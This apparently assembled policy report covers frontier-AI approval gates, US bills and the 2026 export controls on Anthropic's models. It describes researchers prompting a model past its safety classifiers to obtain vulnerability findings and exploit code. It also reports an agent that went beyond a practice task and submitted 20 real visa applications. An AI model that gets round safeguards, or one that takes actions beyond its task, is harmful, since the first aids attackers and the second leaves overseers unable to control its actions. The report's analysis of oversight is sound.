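An approval gate needs a rule for what happens if officials miss the deadline. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA acted within 60 days. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more information, which restarted the clock. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of both safety and effectiveness. Automatic permission protects developers from slow officials but can let a product through before its review is finished. Automatic refusal prevents this, though the agency could then block a product by doing nothing. Allowing a limited extension with written reasons reduces both risks.

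An appeal is of little use to a developer if it takes too long. At about $9 million a day, a six-month appeal would cost the developer in the revenue example roughly $1.6 billion, even if it won. A technical panel could rule within two weeks, and a court could then review the ruling for legal errors. The model should normally stay off the market during the appeal, because publishing the weights in the meantime would make the result irrelevant.

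Approval also has to be reversible, since people discover new uses for a model after release. Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating the risk assessment whenever important new information appears. If the developer keeps the model on its own machines, it can withdraw access within hours, but this will disrupt customers who have built products on it. Approving release in stages limits that disruption. A developer could first serve a few hundred vetted users, then businesses, then everyone, with permission for each expansion depending on what happened in the previous stage.

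### China's filing system

China already has an approval gate for public chatbots and other generative AI services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They do not cover systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

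In China, the provider first tests its own system and prepares a file on the training data, the safeguards and the test results. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, checks the file and tests the system. The national office then does the final review and issues a filing number. A company that only builds on a model with a filing usually has to complete a simpler local registration.

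A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks under five headings: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical information. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When people check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The system must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit is sensible to copy, because without it a model could pass by refusing almost everything.

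The sample size is another strength. A model that answered 88% of questions acceptably would have about a 3% chance of reaching a 90% pass mark on 1,000 questions, compared with 23% on 200. Officials have also handled many applications, and the regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025.

These totals show that a gate can process hundreds of products, but not that it makes them safe from catastrophic misuse. The standard mostly tests what a system says, and it lists political content first. An official who copied the procedure would still need to add tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national capacity, treats filing rules and records of actual intervention as separate evidence, and the number of filings is evidence only about the rules.

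### American proposals

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing for advanced AI in a 2023 framework. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, is narrower. It would bar a company from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the company took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, but release would not depend on the test results. The minimum penalty is $1 million a day, while a delay costs $9 million a day in the revenue example. A court would have to impose a penalty well above the minimum to deter a company of that size.

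OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that this works more like a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule than a gate. Publicity and lawsuits may be enough to discipline a developer over ordinary faults, but they would not undo a catastrophe.

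The House FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to government-licensed independent verifiers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power is broader than a release gate because it covers unreleased models, but developers would not need permission unless the Secretary intervened.

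In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a duty of care requiring developers to take reasonable precautions. Under this duty, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that the negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role in blocking a release, but had not decided how much power the government would have.

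Anthropic's position changed during the year. In June Amodei called for giving the government power to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety standards. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let the government act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Reuters reported that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to inform the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only a federal judge in Washington could then suspend the model.

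| Proposal | Main duty | Who could stop a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Take part in government testing before deployment | The law itself bars deployment by a developer that does not take part | Not enacted |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Submit the most capable models to CAISI before release | No one, on the strength of the evaluation alone | A company proposal |
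| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Publish, report and submit to licensed verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | In committee, with Trahan preparing a new version |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Take reasonable precautions and prove it on request | The government, perhaps through a court | Not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Test, publish findings and accept independent evaluation | A federal judge, for an imminent risk above the stated level | A company proposal |

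Suppose an evaluator found, a week before release, that a model gave novices useful help with a biological weapon, but nobody knew of anyone planning to use it that way. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could publish the finding and release the model anyway. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced or Anthropic's draft, the outcome would depend on whether an official or a judge considered the risk imminent. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have ensured testing, but the bad result would not itself prevent release. A gate like the one in *Certified Safe* would hold the model until the developer fixed the problem.

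Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The difference is partly that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act without waiting for a judge. Trahan's revisions of 19 November would go further and let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). That power would deal with the biological weapon example better than a test of imminence, because officials could act on a weakness before anyone exploited it.

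Some proposals are stricter. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and would send high-risk systems to isolated government facilities for testing before release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed.

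None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and bills that have not passed by early January must start again in the new Congress. Trahan may advance her new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). As of 29 November, she had released a summary but no full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). President Trump, who could veto any of these bills, said in September that existing powers were enough.

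### Can the tester keep up?

Khan argues that OpenAI's proposed requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to review their models, since a developer could release its model whenever CAISI ran out of time. Twenty covered releases a year, at 30 days each, would mean an average of about 1.6 reviews open at any time. Two teams could complete 24 reviews a year, which appears to leave a margin.

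Companies do not release models at regular intervals. In September 2026 they released or announced seven notable models, on the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 21st, 22nd, 28th and 30th. If each had first needed a 30-day review, all seven reviews would have been open at once around 31 August.

The table shows what two teams could have done. Each team takes the oldest waiting file and needs 30 days to finish it. A review stops when the developer may release the model. The last two columns allow one extension of up to 30 days, close to the remedy Khan suggests, and assume no new files arrive in the meantime.

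| Planned release | Days of review with automatic permission | Days of review with an extension | Delay from the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 30 | 30 | None |
| 2 September | 30 | 30 | None |
| 3 September | 2 | 30 | 28 days |
| 21 September | 19 | 30 | 11 days |
| 22 September | 19 | 21 | 30 days |
| 28 September | 7 | 26 | 30 days |
| 30 September | 8 | 8 | 30 days |

With automatic permission, only two of the seven models would have had a full review, even though the teams had enough capacity for the whole year. The model due on 3 September would have had two days. Developers could also exploit the rule by filing when they knew the queue was long. Khan's point therefore holds, and capacity should be judged at the busiest time.

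An extension would raise the number of full reviews from two to four but add a total of 129 days of delay across the seven models. At $9 million a day, that would come to about $1.2 billion in lost or postponed sales. If officials had no deadline, every model would get a full review, but the last would wait until 30 November, 61 days late. Without automatic permission, a shortage of testers delays releases instead of letting models out unchecked.

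Seven teams would have avoided both problems. They would spend only about 23% of the year on these reviews, but they could use the rest to develop tests and check models already in use. The draft Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Khan expects the shortage to be of specialists, because industry pays them so much more, and of secure facilities for classified work. Developers could help pay, as drug companies have through FDA fees since 1992, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

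The example probably exaggerates the need, because some of the seven may have been minor updates or fallen below a sensible threshold. OpenAI would exempt smaller changes from new evaluations and delay the requirement until CAISI had enough staff and expertise. But reaching full capacity may take years. In the meantime, the government could start with a short list of the most dangerous capabilities and review the riskiest models first, regardless of when they arrived.

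### Objections to a gate

Critics worry that an approval gate would protect established companies from competition. A $5 million review would be trivial for Anthropic but would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earned $50 million a year. Khan compares the effect to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. The proposed FRONTIER Act would vary its duties with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which small companies can try products under supervision. A start-up that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford a review, so free government testing should relieve most of the remaining burden.

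Developers' influence over the rules is harder to prevent. CAISI needs people who have worked at frontier developers, and some will want to go back, so they may favor those companies. Cooling-off periods and published test methods reduce that risk, but they also make the jobs less attractive to the few people qualified for them.

A gate could also slow the people who defend computer systems. A model that finds software flaws lets defenders repair them, and a month's wait gives attackers with another model an advantage. The usual solution is to give trusted defenders access during the review. Under Executive Order 14409, though, the government gets access first, so defenders could still have to wait. OpenAI's blueprint would let companies share a model with outside testing partners before or during the evaluation. Giving defenders and the government access on the same day would help defenders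 sooner, though each additional user is another possible source of a leak.

Developers cannot recall open weights, which justifies requiring stronger evidence before publication than before hosted access. Supporters of open models object that no developer could prove that every future modification will be harmless, so a strict burden of proof would amount to a ban, which might face a constitutional challenge. A government could first require a period of hosted access, perhaps 90 days, and then allow publication unless officials found a specific serious danger. This would delay researchers' access to the weights but provide more evidence about how people use the model.

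Foreign developers are the hardest problem. If American companies have to wait for approval and Chinese companies do not, the gate could move customers and research abroad without making anyone safer. A government can partly address this by applying the gate to any company that serves the domestic market, wherever it is based, as China's filing rules do. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests similar rules across countries and a link to export controls, so that developers gain less by moving. None of this would stop a private user from downloading weights published abroad. A national gate can therefore delay access to an open model's capabilities only until a developer outside its reach publishes an equally capable model.

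## Steering by case-by-case discretion: the United States in 2026

An approval gate gives a developer a trigger, a deadline and a test that it can read in advance. The United States had no such gate in 2026, so officials used powers that Congress had written for other purposes and decided each case as it came up. They did this twice with Anthropic, for opposite purposes. In February the Pentagon tried to make the company drop two restrictions on military use of its models. In June the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models because officials thought the safeguards were too weak.

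### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon on terms that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. It argued that current models were too unreliable to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI could combine scattered personal data into a detailed record of someone's life faster than the law could respond. The Pentagon answered that laws and military policy already governed both uses, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

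On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave those that relied on them six months to switch. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Losing the contract would have been an ordinary result of failing to agree terms with a customer, but the label also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

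The Pentagon had a fair point about accountability, since voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's terms of service. That is a good reason to refuse a contract and buy elsewhere, but a much weaker reason to tell other companies not to use the product. The Pentagon could easily buy elsewhere. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank.

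The pressure does not appear to have changed Anthropic's two limits. The company went to court, and by early November it had asked the full appeals court to review its case, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026). The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, or about 27 hours of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it had reached by the end of July. The company grew quickly despite the label, though it might have grown faster without it. A smaller developer that depended on defence work would have found it much harder to refuse.

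Other parts of the government were meanwhile working closely with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of talks with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several White House offices about the approach behind Executive Order 14409. Three days after signing that order, the president told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A developer trying to please the government in spring 2026 therefore faced several departments that wanted different things.

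### What the June order did not promise

Under the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, a developer could also ask whether a model still under development counted as a covered frontier model. But under section 5(c) of the text in the Federal Register, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If a review ran to 60 days or an official leaked a trade secret, the developer could not sue for a breach of the order. The order also disclaimed any licensing requirement but left existing powers such as export controls untouched.

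Taking part has drawbacks beyond the delay. The Congressional Research Service warns that officials may ask probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that collecting these details in government systems could attract attackers. The order relies on existing funds. In June, before agencies had written the framework, a developer was therefore weighing uncertain drawbacks against promises it could not enforce.

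### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report that week.

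The legal analysis *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) dates the Commerce Department's letter to 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter told Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Rozenshtein describes this as the first time the United States had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department most likely relied on an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation.

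The two sides disagree about nearly everything that led up to the letter. The administration's case comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whom Rozenshtein quotes; an unnamed senior official in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*; and an October interview with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, which Infobae summarises. Anthropic's case comes from its public statements and from people close to the company who spoke to Fox Business.

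| Point in dispute | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass | It opened up dangerous cyber abilities, enough to make a cyberweapon work | It revealed a few minor flaws that were already known |
| The request | Fix the problem or withdraw the model | Withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details of the problem |
| The response | Anthropic brushed off the concern and refused | Anthropic never refused to fix anything, and its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
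| The reason for the controls | A last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety | A misunderstanding about a narrow bypass, and a standard that would stop new models across the industry |

Michael added that the controls came two hours after Anthropic refused to withdraw the model, but no one has independently confirmed this. The two accounts of the conversation may both be partly true, since an official who wanted the model offline within 90 minutes could have taken a request for more details as a refusal.

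Multiple sources told Fox Business that officials had told Anthropic the launch was the first test case for the new executive order. If so, Anthropic may have fallen short of expectations that officials had not yet written down.

The technical dispute is easier to examine. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but other laboratories could repeat them if they had the Amazon report. If the results are right, attackers could already get almost everything that withdrawing Fable 5 denied them.

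Officials did not have those results on Friday evening. A technique that gets one forbidden answer out of a model may get others, and taking the model offline for a day or two to check is a precaution with little downside. That argument supports a short pause better than the nearly three-week pause that followed.

### What Anthropic changed

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, because a dangerous one might look similar. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had got the model to answer a request within this margin, one that involved routine defensive work.

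After the letter, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the reported technique. It says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, a user who made 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. A developer can also suspend an account that triggers repeated blocks.

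CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they found both "extraordinarily strong". This is encouraging about the new safeguards, but it casts doubt on the government's reason for the controls, which was that the old ones were too weak. However, the public learned of the finding from Anthropic, and a fuller account from CAISI might be less favorable.

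Anthropic said that the new classifier would block harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The government had acted to improve cybersecurity, but CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending computer systems.

Officials eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June they lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. That term is vague, and the Commerce Department kept the power to send another letter.

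Anthropic made four commitments when the controls ended:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, with its own staff assigned to help.
- It will quickly investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
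- It will work with the government and other companies on a common voluntary standard.

Anthropic describes these as partly an extension of nearly two years of testing with the government, so they cannot all be attributed to the June letter. The new classifier is easier to attribute to the letter, because Anthropic trained it to stop the specific technique in the Amazon report. The company might have fixed the flaw anyway, but probably not with both models offline and officials deciding when they could return.

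### OpenAI's limited launch

On 26 June, the day officials partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI as saying that the government had asked for a limited preview and knew who was taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, according to an Axios report that the think tank cites, the administration allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

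No published law or order required OpenAI to wait, but two weeks earlier the government had shown what could happen to a model it was worried about. A calculation using the $9 million a day from the earlier revenue example shows how much that could influence a developer.

Waiting 12 days would cost the developer about $108 million. If it expected a letter to keep its model offline for 60 days, the letter would cost $540 million, so it should agree to the request if refusing raised the chance of a letter by more than 20 percentage points. If it expected a 19-day suspension, like Anthropic's, the letter would cost about $171 million, and refusing would have to raise the chance by about 63 points. Threatening a suspension of uncertain length therefore gives officials more influence than threatening one with a fixed limit, because a cautious developer prepares for the longer suspension.

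The calculation depends on how much refusing raises the risk of receiving a letter, not on the total risk. In the first example, if a cooperative developer already had a 10% chance of receiving one, refusing would have to raise that chance above 30% for agreeing to be worthwhile. Officials who act against cooperative companies weaken their own leverage, because developers then have less to gain by agreeing.

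OpenAI's delay and its stated reason are on record. The idea that fear of export controls made the company agree is a sensible guess. It had other reasons to cooperate, including its government contracts and perhaps its own concerns about the model.

### The unpublished review framework

On 3 August *SiliconANGLE* ran the headline "White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework". The finished framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of the basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether a developer that joined could still share its models with foreign governments.

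If the American framework restricted sharing models with foreign governments, a company that already lets Britain's AI Security Institute test its models would have to leave that review to join the American one. Two reviewers with different tests would probably find more problems than one.

It is also unclear which developers have joined. Anthropic has promised early access and OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before its launch, but both did so before the framework existed. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, Lutnick and two White House officials raised the tests at a meeting on 12 November, and participation was still voluntary.

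The government has a good reason to keep the cyber tests secret, because a published test would help developers train for it and might teach attackers something. It has much less reason to hide the deadlines, the list of participants or what happens when the government and a developer disagree. Unless those terms are public, outsiders can't check whether officials apply them equally.

### The Super Intelligence Force

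On 4 October President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, whose name reflects his order that agencies call AI "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy*, the other leaders are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office. They are to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend how the government can respond better under existing powers.

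The task force's first case was an accident at Anthropic. Between May and August, a model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government, and the department processed none of the applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" and inadequate correction would "not be tolerated", but did not specify the penalty.

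Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. If the 120 days began then, its work is due in mid-February 2027. The task force put Michael in charge of a system for reporting breaches, bypasses and other incidents, and did not discuss new laws or rules. On 16 October, three agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

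Clayton went further in an interview on 17 October, saying that the public wanted to see the government as "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. Clayton did not explain who would have to report, what they would have to report, or under which law.

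Michael was more specific about the threat, vowing in October to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. He said existing laws were more than sufficient, basing this on his own reading and on what Ferguson had told him. Officials had presented the controls in June as a response to a particular flaw, but Michael now described them as a penalty for failing to cooperate, without saying what cooperation required.

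On 4 November the Pentagon's chief technology officer promised to publish all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers "in the next week or two". He argued that the alternative was "535 legislators" writing a rule that could kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Such a list would help developers a good deal by at least showing them which powers officials think the government has. It does not appear to have been published by early December.

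By then the administration had also changed its approach to incidents. The task force had threatened consequences for late reports, but a month later, at the meeting on 12 November, its officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, to encourage companies to report serious ones. They thought older grounds for enforcement might be out of date and were discouraging companies from sharing information.

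On 5 November the Justice Department set up a separate unit whose stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). On 3 December the unit announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' internal controls on AI. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what a system may do alone. Prosecutors still decide case by case, but a company that knows what they will look at can prepare. Neither Michael's threat nor the June letter helped developers prepare in this way.

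### Speed and fit to new facts

The strongest argument for discretion is speed. Anthropic's models were offline three days after their release, whereas none of the bills that would have created a similar power had passed by December. If the Amazon report had shown that anyone could use Fable 5 to attack a power grid, three days would have been an impressive response, and waiting for Congress would have been disastrous.

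Officials could also adjust their decision as the facts changed. They restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations before releasing Fable 5 to the public, and they accepted a new safeguard that no statute had provided for. A law written in 2024 would probably have set a computing threshold and included no rules for judging a classifier.

However, officials could act only through the powers they had. The danger was that someone would use Fable 5 to attack a computer system, which an American could do as easily as a foreigner. The letter restricted users by nationality because export controls work that way. It protected against American attackers only because Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality. A company that could do so could have complied while leaving the bypass available to Americans.

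The nationality rule could also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein points out that export controls may keep foreign researchers, including some needed to fix a model, from working on it. A legal power designed for this problem would have restricted the dangerous function and let the company's own engineers keep working.

### What unpredictability does to developers

When the controls began, Anthropic did not know what would end them. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June, a day after the partial clearance, that it was still unclear what the company had to do to satisfy the government. A developer cannot judge whether complying is worthwhile if officials have not said what they want.

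*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that some executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation came to regard his case-by-case controls as worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Cybersecurity Dive found continuing concern in the industry after the controls ended, and calls for a more formal process. Companies often complain about regulation, so this is weak evidence of actual harm. The calls for rules are still notable, because companies would normally resist them.

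Anthropic blames part of the problem on the lack of an agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The measure would score how much a bypass adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone else could find the technique.

Officials and Anthropic would still have disagreed in June, but their disagreement would have been testable. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure by Anthropic's account, because weaker models could do the same, and high by Sacks's. CAISI could have had an answer within days by giving the same task to several public models.

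A shared measure would also avoid rewarding weaker safeguards. If officials treated every successful bypass as a reason for controls, a developer with a wide safety margin would have more bypasses counted against it than one with a narrow margin, because it blocks more harmless requests that users could trick the model into answering. That developer could reduce its risk of a shutdown by blocking less. Counting only bypasses that reach dangerous material would remove this incentive.

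Investors might also avoid companies whose main product officials can switch off overnight, and developers might open offices abroad. Rozenshtein expected a prolonged ban to reduce confidence in the American industry, but the controls ended before anyone could test that forecast. Anthropic's revenue in July suggests that the 19-day suspension did no lasting damage to its sales. But the estimate of about $171 million for a suspension of that length leaves out the effect on customers who had begun to depend on Fable 5 and had to find a substitute on a Friday night.

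### Unequal treatment

The government treated similar companies differently, sending Anthropic a legal order and OpenAI a request. Rozenshtein adds that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, although Anthropic said those models could find the same flaws.

Officials may have had innocent reasons for treating the models differently. OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6, so a request was enough, and no one had brought officials an alarming report about the other models. But after the Pentagon dispute, outsiders had reason to doubt that officials were judging Anthropic's model on its merits. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. His comment does not show why the Commerce Department acted, but it makes the department's decision harder to trust.

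Michael's position raises a similar problem. He works for the department that Anthropic is fighting in court, has said he expects the government to win, and is designing the system through which Anthropic must report its mistakes. He has promised to treat the company as fairly as any other laboratory. He may well do so, but a different official could run the system without needing to make that promise.

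The Center for American Progress imagines more serious abuses, such as a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delaying a company while a competitor in which his family had invested went ahead. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but worries that under a secret framework the public might never find out. It also concedes that another administration might have acted as this one did over Mythos.

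### Whether developers will disclose less

The June controls began with a report of a flaw, which gives the next person who finds one a reason to hesitate before reporting it. Suppose a developer discovers a bypass and expects a shutdown to cost $170 million. If it reports the flaw, there is a 50% chance that officials will suspend the model, for an expected loss of $85 million. If it hides the flaw, there is a 20% chance that officials will find out and suspend the model, for an expected loss of $34 million. The penalty for being caught hiding the flaw would have to exceed $255 million to make reporting the cheaper choice.

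If officials suspended the model after only 10% of honest reports, the expected loss from reporting would fall to $17 million, and honesty would cost less than concealment even with no penalty for concealing. Restraint towards companies that come forward can therefore encourage honesty more than a severe punishment they expect to escape. The same reasoning supports treating failure and concealment differently in a grant.

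The November recommendation follows this logic and, as reported, would limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents, but it may address the wrong fear. Nothing reported about it suggests that it would stop the Commerce Department from sending an export-control letter, as it did to Anthropic after the Amazon report. A company that worried more about losing its product than about a fine would gain little from the liability limit.

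It is too early to know whether companies are reporting less. Anthropic reported the visa incident after going through the June controls, which is slight evidence against the prediction, though it may have expected the State Department to notice 20 strange applications anyway. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by GovAI, finds that the public learned of recent incidents mainly through independent researchers, government evaluators and disclosures by the companies involved. Existing rules did not reliably reveal them. California officials said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A decline in voluntary disclosure could therefore go unnoticed for some time.

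Outside researchers face the same problem. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models, so it also lost business when its researchers' findings reached the government. Next time, a company in that position might tell only the developer, who would fix the flaw without officials learning of it.

### Limits that would keep the speed

Officials could remove some of the uncertainty while keeping most of the speed. If the June letter had stated the exact finding, Anthropic could have started working on the problem on Friday night instead of arguing about what it was. The letter could also have specified the condition for ending the controls, such as a CAISI test in which the model blocked the reported technique at least 99% of the time.

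An expiry date would also help. The letter could have lapsed after 14 days unless an official not involved in the first decision signed a renewal with written reasons. Officials would then have had to justify the last five days of Anthropic's suspension. At $9 million a day, an initial order would cost the developer in the example at most $126 million, and officials could still extend it if the danger proved real.

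To reduce unequal treatment, the government could run the same test on comparable models before renewing an order. If several rivals also failed, officials would have to restrict them all or explain why one company posed a special danger. This would mean more work for CAISI, but it would show whether withdrawing a single model made the public safer.

The government could adopt these limits without waiting for Congress, though a later administration could drop them. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for restricting models. The Center for American Progress wants temporary powers with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Amodei remained open to government control after Anthropic's experience. On 2 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) relayed an Axios report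 that he had again suggested letting the government block training or releases. Sacks called his plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

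## Keeping direct regulation in reserve

The power to regulate can change a developer's behaviour even when officials don't use it, because the developer considers what might happen if it refuses a voluntary request. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) gives the example of European, Japanese and Korean carmakers, which agreed with the European Commission to cut the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. The carmakers made progress but fell behind their targets, and in 2009 the EU passed binding limits. The threat of a law produced some cuts, but the agreement also delayed the law by about ten years.

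### What a threatened law is worth

The standard model comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator asks a company to reduce its pollution voluntarily. If the company refuses, the legislature may pass a law that requires a reduction. The company accepts if the request costs no more than it expects the law to cost, and a subsidy for accepting raises that limit. Let V be the cost of the voluntary demand, M the cost of the mandate, p the chance that the mandate passes after a refusal, and S the subsidy. The company accepts when:

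**V ≤ pM + S**

Suppose a law on testing and security would cost an AI developer $400 million. The table shows the most expensive voluntary demand the developer would accept.

| Chance of the law after a refusal | No subsidy | $50 million subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 million | $70 million |
| 30% | $120 million | $170 million |
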